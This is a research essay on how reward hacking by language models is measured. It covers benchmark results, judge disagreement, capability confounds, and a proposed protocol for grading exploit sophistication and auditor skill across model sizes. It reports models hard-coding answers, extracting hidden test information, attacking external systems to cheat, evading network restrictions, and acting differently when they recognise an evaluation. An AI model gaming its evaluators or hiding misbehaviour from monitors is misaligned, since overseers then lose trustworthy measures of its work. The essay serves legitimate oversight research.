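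EvilGenie's hacking rates depend heavily on what counts as hacking. On well-posed problems, Anthropic's Claude Code agent hard-coded answers 2.1% of the time, but 20.7% of its programs were "heuristic" solutions that don't solve the problem in general. Three of those passed every visible and hidden test. EvilGenie classes heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour but leaves them out of its hacking rate. The comparison of ten models also relies on a single judge, GPT-5. Apart from spot checks, nobody reviewed the samples that the automated methods passed as legitimate, so exploits subtle enough to fool the judge would make a model's measured hacking rate too low.

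Incident-Arena is the only one of the five with a graded scale. A suspicion score of at least 0.3 puts a run in the attempt tier, and 0.85 or more puts it in the exploit tier. If the run also passes the task, it counts as a successful exploit. Better-disguised exploits should get lower suspicion scores, so a higher tier does not necessarily mean a more sophisticated exploit.

The judges also disagree about where runs belong. Four of them scored the same 2,272 runs.

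| Judge | Any suspicion | Exploit tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Even the strictest judge put only about 73 runs in the exploit tier, spread over ten models, and that judge was itself one of the ten. The comparison omits another 728 runs, mostly because at least one judge refused to score them. Refusals were probably most common among the runs that looked most like hacking. The judges agreed more on how suspicious runs were relative to each other than on their tier labels, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.85, so the raw scores may be more useful than the tiers.

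### Trends in opposite directions

In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, passed 54% of the impossible tasks in one set of software repairs and 76% in another. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse of the general pattern, with larger gaps in weaker models. EvilGenie shows no significant trend in cheating over time across all its models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

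Task success and exploit rate were only weakly correlated across the 13 models in Thaman's results, at about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no exploits, while o3 succeeded almost as often and had an exploit rate of 11.8%.

The trend can also reverse within a single benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited passing runs by successive models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one passing attempt confirmed as reward hacking.

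| Developer | Early model | Peak | Newest model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Had the study ended one release earlier, it would have reported a steep rise.

Some of the disagreement comes from SpecBench's definition of hacking. Nearly every model passes nearly all the visible tests, so $s_{\text{visible}}$ is close to 1 and the gap is roughly $1 - s_{\text{hidden}}$, the failure rate on the hidden tests. Weaker models fail more hidden tests, so the definition almost guarantees that the gap shrinks as capability rises. Zhao and colleagues argue correctly that a genuine solution would pass both suites, but an honest attempt by a weak model would fail the hidden one. They report that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from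 features that worked separately but not together. Such programs are evaluator exploits in the same sense as the sorting program, but a fall in their number mainly reflects better programming.

### Why the models are hard to compare

A stronger model solves more tasks honestly, which leaves it fewer occasions to cheat. Suppose a model cheats only on tasks it can't solve. If it solves a share $h$ of the tasks and exploits a share $g$ of the rest, then

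$$\text{exploit rate} = (1 - h)\,g$$

Suppose a weak model solves half the tasks and exploits the evaluator on 20% of the others, for an overall exploit rate of 10%. A strong model solves 90% and exploits the evaluator on 60% of the others, for an overall rate of 6%. The strong model has the lower overall rate even though it is three times as likely to exploit a task it can't solve. If the weak model solves 10% of a harder set and the strong one solves 40%, the same behavior on unsolved tasks gives overall rates of 18% and 36%, so the strong model now has the higher rate.

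Thaman's harder variants show this effect in real models. They have more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the rises are small enough that each could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A fixed benchmark that becomes too easy may therefore show a decline in exploits that wouldn't appear on harder tasks. EvilGenie acknowledges that hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

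Science questions show a similar pattern. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) measured the share of correct answers that models reached by guessing or searching instead of deriving them. That share rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Weaker models were more likely to take these shortcuts. The figures are probably too low, because the detector found only 61% of the cases that human experts had identified.

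ImpossibleBench avoids the problem by setting $h$ to zero, but its rates then depend on whether a model can carry out an exploit as well as on whether it will. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which is the opposite of Thaman's result on difficulty. The two results are compatible. Making an honest solution harder makes the shortcut more attractive, but ImpossibleBench's tasks have no honest solution, so added complexity mostly makes cheating harder, because the agent still has to understand the code.

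Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product, can matter more than general ability for how often a model exploits its evaluator. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, and they succeeded at similar rates in Thaman's tests (77.8% and 81.2%). But V3, which DeepSeek tuned mainly on examples, exploited 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training and found that the exploit rate rose by 32% to 170%. Part of that increase may come from greater ability, because before the training some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The study also can't show whether training made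 the exploits subtler, because the researchers kept them simple so that weak models could attempt them.

A comparison between a Claude model and a GPT model is therefore partly a comparison of their training recipes. Varying the model size while holding the recipe fixed removes this confound. The rubric study did this and found the same exploitation pattern at three policy sizes.

How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. On one set of impossible tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On another set, giving it the option to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Effects this large could easily obscure a difference between two generations of models.

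Luo and colleagues call their comparison descriptive because they didn't equalise the conditions across models. Agents in different runs had different access to the network and to the project's history, where many of the exploits came from. The comparison also excludes tasks that a model fails, which often happens when it stops exploiting them. This exclusion explains little of the fall between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because the rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both models passed. But the zero for GPT-6 Astra could reflect better behaviour, fewer opportunities or exploits that the judges missed.

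Hacking can inflate capability scores, so a chart of hacking against capability needs a score without this problem. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Whether incidents show growing sophistication

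*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in September, finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often, but concludes that they hack in more sophisticated ways.

The evidence is mostly a sequence of incidents. Rogero begins with older game-playing systems that stumbled on simple tricks, then turns to recent language models:

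- METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark.
- In March 2026, Anthropic found that the same model had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, and in two runs had recovered the answers.
- In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden information about a task's tests.
- In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in order to cheat on tests.

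The later cases clearly involve more steps than the early ones. But METR's rates, which supply some of the most striking examples, aren't a series of comparable measurements. METR's 2025 figures for o3 were 0.7% on one set of tasks and, as Luo and colleagues cite them, 30.4% on another. For GPT-5, according to EvilGenie, METR found hacking in 18 of 789 runs on the two sets together, or 2.3%. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 comes from yet another benchmark. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR cautions that prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

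A list of notable incidents also doesn't show how many runs it took to produce them. If every model, weak or strong, produced a spectacular exploit once in a million runs, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 10% over 100,000 runs and nearly 100% over ten million. As people use agents more, the most impressive known exploit will become more impressive even if the models don't change.

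The length of an exploit also depends on the defences around the test. Rogero notes that agents often escalate when developers close an easier route. The number of steps may therefore reflect the environment as much as the model, as in the word-guessing game where researchers set the difficulty of the hack by moving a file. For example, in an early version of Incident-Arena with a badly built environment, Claude Opus 5 took control of part of the grading system. In the finished version, neither Claude judge placed any run in the exploit tier.

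The incidents do show what models can do, since one case is enough to establish an ability. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, however inclined it was to cheat. This is very plausible, and it makes a rise in the most sophisticated exploits likely. The typical exploit may not have changed much. Most of the violations that Luo and colleagues confirmed used a few recurring methods, especially using solutions that the benchmark had left accessible to the agent. To show a trend in typical exploits, researchers would have to give old and new models the same tasks, access and number of runs, and MIRI's incidents differ in all three.

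Rogero's other line of evidence is explicit planning. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with a stated rationale. That figure pools many models, so it can't show a rise as models become more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned exploitable features of a task more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether the models thought about these features more or only wrote about them more.

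Stated plans are also uncertain evidence of deliberate cheating. Many of the rationales in Thaman's benchmark describe the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own cheating, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

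### From finished models back to training

A finished model may have a low exploit rate even if the policy found exploits in training, because developers may have patched the environment or trained the behaviour away. Beigi and colleagues' coding model, for example, nearly stopped hacking under repaired tests but soon resumed when the faulty ones were restored. Conversely, a model that cheats on an impossible task may never have seen a similar task in training.

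SpecBench comes closest to reproducing the selection that happens in training. Its agents write a series of candidate programs, and an outer search keeps those that do best on the visible tests. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a large lookup table that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table based on its visible score, without any understanding of the tests. But the agent's weights never changed, so the run doesn't show how much training a policy would need to learn to write such exploits.

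Direct evidence from the training of large models is scarce. The o3 checkpoints showed grader sensitivity rising through one training run, but grader sensitivity measures the policy rather than any particular exploit. Rogero also describes models in training at OpenAI that exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash revealed it. Those two months are elapsed time, not hours spent looking for the exploit, so they don't give a time to detection. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system.

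## A protocol for tracking sophistication across model sizes

Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. To test this directly, researchers could train policies of several sizes against the same evaluators and grade the exploits they find. Nobody seems to have done this. The design proposed below combines methods that researchers have already used separately.

### The study step by step

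1. Choose three or more policies from one model family, such as the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.
2. Choose several training evaluators, such as an LLM judge, a rubric grader and a thin test suite. Pair each with a stricter standard that stays hidden from training, such as an answer key or a full test suite.
3. Before training, sample every starting policy to measure how often it succeeds honestly and how often it already produces known exploit patterns. Write down which pattern each run should exploit first, and when.
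4. Train every policy against every evaluator with the same recipe and at least three random seeds. Save a checkpoint and a batch of outputs every 10 steps.
5. Collect the outputs that the training evaluator accepts and the hidden standard rejects. Have people check a sample of them, and group the rest into patterns by a published rule.
6. Mix these exploits with honest outputs to the same prompts, remove anything that identifies the policy or the training step, and send the mixture to the auditors.
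7. Take all five measures on the same patterns.

Researchers can read the discovery cost from the training log and use the exposures from step 3 to see how much of it is due to rarity. They can measure the detection rate with automated auditors, the time to detection with human reviewers working under two different time limits, and the transfer rate with evaluators not used in training. Measuring grader sensitivity takes a lot of fine-tuning, so researchers could limit it to the two or three most common patterns at each model size.

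Much of this follows Lyu and colleagues, who recorded their predictions before training and tested each policy every 10 steps on 100 problems, with two answers to each. They needed only one policy size, though, and comparing sizes raises some new difficulties.

The smallest policies may produce few exploits to grade. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, exploited its tests only 8% of the time. The policies should also have had the same kind of post-training. Beigi and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tuned version was better at explaining exploits in all three. The PRIME score rose from 60% to 68% for OLMo and from 65% to 82% for Llama 3. Comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one would therefore mix the effect of tuning with the effect of size.

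The protocol needs more than one evaluator, because a model's behaviour with one loophole is a poor guide to its behaviour with another. In the games that Roth and colleagues set up, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file but exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs and tampered with them in under 6%.

One run per size isn't enough either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. With only one run at each size, a researcher could easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of scale.

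### Matching compute and honest success

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest existing comparison, using three Qwen2.5 policies of different sizes that shared questions, a training judge, a reference panel and settings. Each size had one run, and the larger policies trained for somewhat fewer steps but used far more compute. The last column of the table shows how many steps each policy would have completed on the smallest policy's compute budget.

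| Policy size | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Steps trained | Steps in 576 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16 GPUs, about 1.5 days | 576 | 475 | 475 |
| 14 billion | 16 GPUs, about 2.5 days | 960 | 450 | 270 |
| 32 billion | 32 GPUs, about 4 days | 3,072 | 400 | 75 |

Training every policy for the same number of steps gives each one the same number of chances to sample an exploit and have it reinforced. Training with equal compute is closer to the choice a developer faces, but here it would stop the largest policy at step 75, possibly before it had learned any exploit. With regular checkpoints, researchers can make both comparisons from the same runs. Three seeds at each size would take about 13,800 GPU-hours for a single evaluator, which probably explains why the rubric study used one seed.

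Researchers also need to match how often policies of different sizes succeed honestly, because this affects how often a policy has a reason to cheat. Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the games became harder, for example when a sliding puzzle started from a more thoroughly shuffled position. Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by sampling the starting policy eight times on each one and calling a problem hard if the policy solved it once or twice. Researchers can do this separately for each model size, so that every policy trains on problems that it initially solves about equally often.

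But the largest policy then works on harder problems than the smallest, and its exploits may differ for that reason alone. Training every size on an additional set of shared problems would help separate the effect of model size from that of problem difficulty. Honest success also changes during training, so researchers should track it at each checkpoint. Roth and colleagues use the win rate in games without a hack, which is convenient but may overstate honest success if models tend to hack in games they would otherwise lose.

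Matching difficulty also makes comparisons fairer when auditors read the model's reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written reasoning more consistently when a problem takes more successive steps than a model can do internally. When a model can do all the steps internally, the written ones can be redundant. If every size worked on the same easy problems, the largest policy's reasoning might reveal less about its exploits just because it had less need to write its steps down.

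### Exploits of known difficulty

Human reviewers come and go during a long study, and they get tired. If they catch fewer exploits in March than in January, the exploits may have become harder to catch or the reviewers may have become worse. Researchers can help distinguish these causes by mixing anchors, which are exploits of known difficulty, into every batch. The difficulty of the anchors doesn't change, so a fall in their catch rate must come from the reviewers.

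Detection anchors, such as the planted defect that made a billing program ignore refunds, could come from earlier studies. They should range from very easy to very hard, and researchers should keep some of them unpublished. Otherwise, a future auditor that saw the answers in its training data may look more skilled than it is.

Discovery needs different anchors, because an exploit that is hard to notice may be easy to find. For example, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer without the required box around it, and the policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. If a larger policy needed 400 steps to learn the same exploit, it would probably be slow to learn any exploit under that recipe. Roth and colleagues placed hidden files at six levels of difficulty, which could serve the same purpose for agents. But they warn that a less capable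 model may trigger a planted bug by accident, and that a model may open a file out of curiosity.

### Putting auditors and exploits on one scale

A detection rate depends on both the auditor and the exploit. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, separates the two. On a school test, it treats the chance of a correct answer as the result of a contest between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies it to graders instead of pupils, with the answers they grade as the questions. For an auditor with skill $\theta$ and an exploit with difficulty $b$, the log-odds of detection are

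$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

Suppose an auditor catches 80% of the anchors and 50% of the new exploits. The log-odds are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for the anchors and $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ for the new exploits. The auditor's skill $\theta$ is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The new exploits are therefore 1.39 log-odds harder than the anchors, which means the odds of catching one are a quarter as high. With 100 exploits of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the log-odds difference would run from about 0.76 to 2.01.

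If the model holds, other auditors should find the same difference in difficulty, even if their catch rates fall by quite different amounts.

| Auditor | Anchors caught | New exploits caught, as predicted | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Middling | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Strong | 95% | 83% | 12 points |

A researcher with only the strong auditor's percentages might conclude that the exploits had hardly changed.

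The predictions also test the model. If the weak auditor caught 60% of the new exploits instead of the predicted 20%, the exploits would have no single difficulty that applied to both auditors. That could easily happen if one auditor read code and the other ran it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) advises treating such a poor fit as information about the raters or the items, rather than adjusting the model until it fits. Here that would mean reporting the two kinds of auditor separately. Researchers should also fit the model to individual exploits where they can, because a group average can hide a mixture of very easy and very hard ones.

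Sachdeva and Boudol compared language models with people as raters of hate speech, using a Rasch model extended with a term for each rater's severity, meaning how much it takes before the rater calls a comment hateful. Across 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold (correlation 0.52). A newer auditor might similarly require more evidence before flagging an exploit, which would lower its catch rate even though its skill had not declined. This is another reason to set every auditor's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on honest outputs.

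Stronger models' ordinary mistakes are also harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. On the Rasch scale, the stronger generator's wrong answers were 2.3 log-odds harder to catch, and this happened outside reinforcement learning. The auditors should therefore also judge wrong outputs that each policy produced before training. If the largest policy's exploits are 1.5 log-odds harder to catch than the smallest one's, but its mistakes before training were already 1.2 log-odds harder to catch, training against the evaluator accounts for only 0.3 log-odds of the difference.

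### Frozen and updated auditors

To find out whether larger policies produce exploits that are harder to detect, researchers need to keep the set of auditors fixed. But developers change their auditors as their models improve, so results from a fixed set are little help in judging whether oversight is getting worse. To measure that, researchers need a second set of auditors that they update as the policies grow. In a study of model sizes, they could pair each policy with an auditor of matching size. If they repeat the study with later generations of models, the second set would contain the best auditors available at the time.

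In this invented example, both sets judge the same exploits, and the last two rows give changes in log-odds since the smallest policy.

| | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the frozen set | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Caught by the updated set | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| Rise in exploit difficulty | – | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Rise in auditor skill | – | 1.10 | 1.25 |

The exploits become harder with each increase in model size. Up to 14 billion parameters, the auditors improve faster than the exploits, so oversight gets better, but by 32 billion the auditors have fallen behind. The researchers would have reported a steady deterioration if they had used only the frozen set, while the updated set alone would have shown good results at 14 billion and no sign that the exploits were already harder.

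*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a similar contest. It gives the overseer and the system being overseen separate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and estimates how each score depends on general capability. It then considers chains in which each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general capability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game but only 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code, the closest of the four games to catching an exploit. These results come from games, but they suggest that auditors' ability to keep pace may depend heavily on the task.

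In that paper, oversight skill also levels off at both ends of the capability range. A frozen set could reach a similar floor, where it catches almost nothing and can't measure further increases in difficulty. The updated set can then replace it, provided both sets judged the same anchors while the frozen set was still useful. Sachdeva and Boudol linked a human scale to a language-model scale through a single shared survey question. Using many anchors would be safer, because an error in the one shared item shifts every score on the new scale.

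### How many human judgements it takes

Human review is the hardest part to scale up. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the smallest policy's exploits in ten minutes, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40% in the largest policy's. The usual requirements are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For two miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of judgements needed at each size is about

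$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 353$$

At ten minutes each, 353 judgements take about 59 hours per model size, or 177 hours for three sizes. That is only slightly more than the 150 hours Wen and colleagues needed for their two tasks.

The real figure would be higher because reviewers must also see honest outputs, or they would learn to reject everything. Including an equal number of honest outputs doubles the reviewing time. Judgements by the same person also tend to be similar. If each reviewer judges 20 exploits and the correlation between those judgements is 0.05, the study needs 1.95 times as many judgements, or about 690 per model size. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%, would require nearly four times as many judgements as the original calculation, or about 1,370 per model size.

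Researchers should spread the judgements over several runs and many patterns. From a thousand judgements of one pattern in one run, they would get a very precise miss rate for that pattern but learn almost nothing about the effect of size. Measuring the first catch also requires many reviewers who each see only a few examples of a pattern.

### One score or five

Researchers could plot a single sophistication score against model size, and developers could set a limit on it. A single score would also make selective reporting harder. With five measures, a researcher can emphasise whichever one rose. If the measures were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one changed significantly by luck.

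But a score needs weights, and the measures can conflict, as discovery cost and detectability did for the leaked answers. Transfer is especially hard to weight because a high rate can go with either a crude exploit or a subtle one. The invented lookup and sorting programs show how much this matters. The marks out of ten are also invented, but they follow the earlier comparison of the two programs.

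| | Lookup program | Sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery cost | 8 | 1 |
| Difficulty for automated auditors | 1 | 6 |
| Time to detection | 1 | 5 |
| Transfer rate | 0 | 9 |
| Grader sensitivity | 8 | 0 |
| Average if transfer adds to the score | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Average without transfer | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Average if transfer lowers the score | 5.6 | 2.6 |

The sorting program is more sophisticated under the first formula and less sophisticated under the other two. Which formula is right depends on what the score is for, so no experiment can settle it.

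A profile, which reports the five results side by side, avoids that choice and is more useful for deciding what to do. If exploits take people longer to catch, developers may need better review tools, whereas a high transfer rate means they need a different kind of reference evaluator. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly argue that exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests and manipulating the environment are distinct mechanisms that researchers shouldn't pool into one exploit rate.

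The profile seems the better default. Researchers can deal with selective reporting by naming their main measure before training and correcting for the number of tests. Merging some results may also be reasonable. If the Rasch model fits both human and automated auditors, their results can share one scale of detection difficulty. If the largest policy's exploits score higher on all four measures other than transfer, every positive weighting of those four ranks them highest. Anyone who still wants a single score could publish it next to the profile and show how the ranking changes under other weights.

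### What developers could publish

Academic groups can probably run this study on policies of up to about 32 billion parameters. Developers would have to run it on larger ones, and some already search their training logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a review of training data, with sections on how often the model mentioned its grader and on reward hacking in training environments. Anthropic also takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, which are the checkpoints this study needs.

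Published exploit rates usually come without any measure of difficulty. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an earlier system card, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Those figures don't measure how hard the successful attempts were to spot.

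Changes between generations are also hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a third-party reading of 13 Anthropic model cards, reports that the company's best current model regularly monitors the training of the next one. This is sensible for safety, but it means the auditors are updated each generation, with no frozen set for comparison. Developers could fix this by also running the previous monitor on a sample of the new transcripts, which would take fairly little compute.

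For each exploit pattern, described in general terms, a developer could publish:

- the step at which the pattern first appeared and how common it became
- the detection and false-alarm rates of a named auditor that stays the same between generations
- the hours of human review before somebody first caught it
- whether an evaluator outside the training run also accepted it
- whether the behaviour continued after the developer closed the loophole.

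Ulurmak and Kurban recommend including the last item in any report of reward hacking, along with the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. Knowing how well the training monitor works would also help. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to get past the monitoring system, but according to a correction, the exercise covered only one key component of that system.

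Developers can search very large volumes of data. While investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Internet access leaves obvious traces, such as web addresses, but an exploit like the sorting program does not, so a developer would have to find it by checking a random sample of accepted outputs against a stricter standard.

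### Realism of the audit setting

Exploits from training logs are especially useful because the policy wrote them in its ordinary training environment. Tests of grader sensitivity and planted anchors, like audits of finished models, put the policy in a setting that researchers built, and it may behave better if it recognises the test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. If larger policies are better at recognising tests, their exploits could seem to become rarer or simpler with size even if only their caution has changed.

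Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to measure how realistic coding audits are. They showed an LLM judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and recorded how often the judge mistook the audit for real use. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. When Petri, an automated auditing tool, ran audits for reward hacking, the rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when Petri could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

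The greater realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked. This is mildly reassuring, but each condition had only 50 audits, so a change of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were large. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model may change its behaviour only once it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and the models in these audits may not have been close to that certain.

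Real materials help less when the task looks like a test. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the realism rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials then raised it only to 19.3%. A study of exploits should therefore take its tasks from the training environments wherever possible. It should also report a realism rate for each policy size, preferably from a judge at least as capable as the policy, because the largest policy may recognize a test that the smallest does not.
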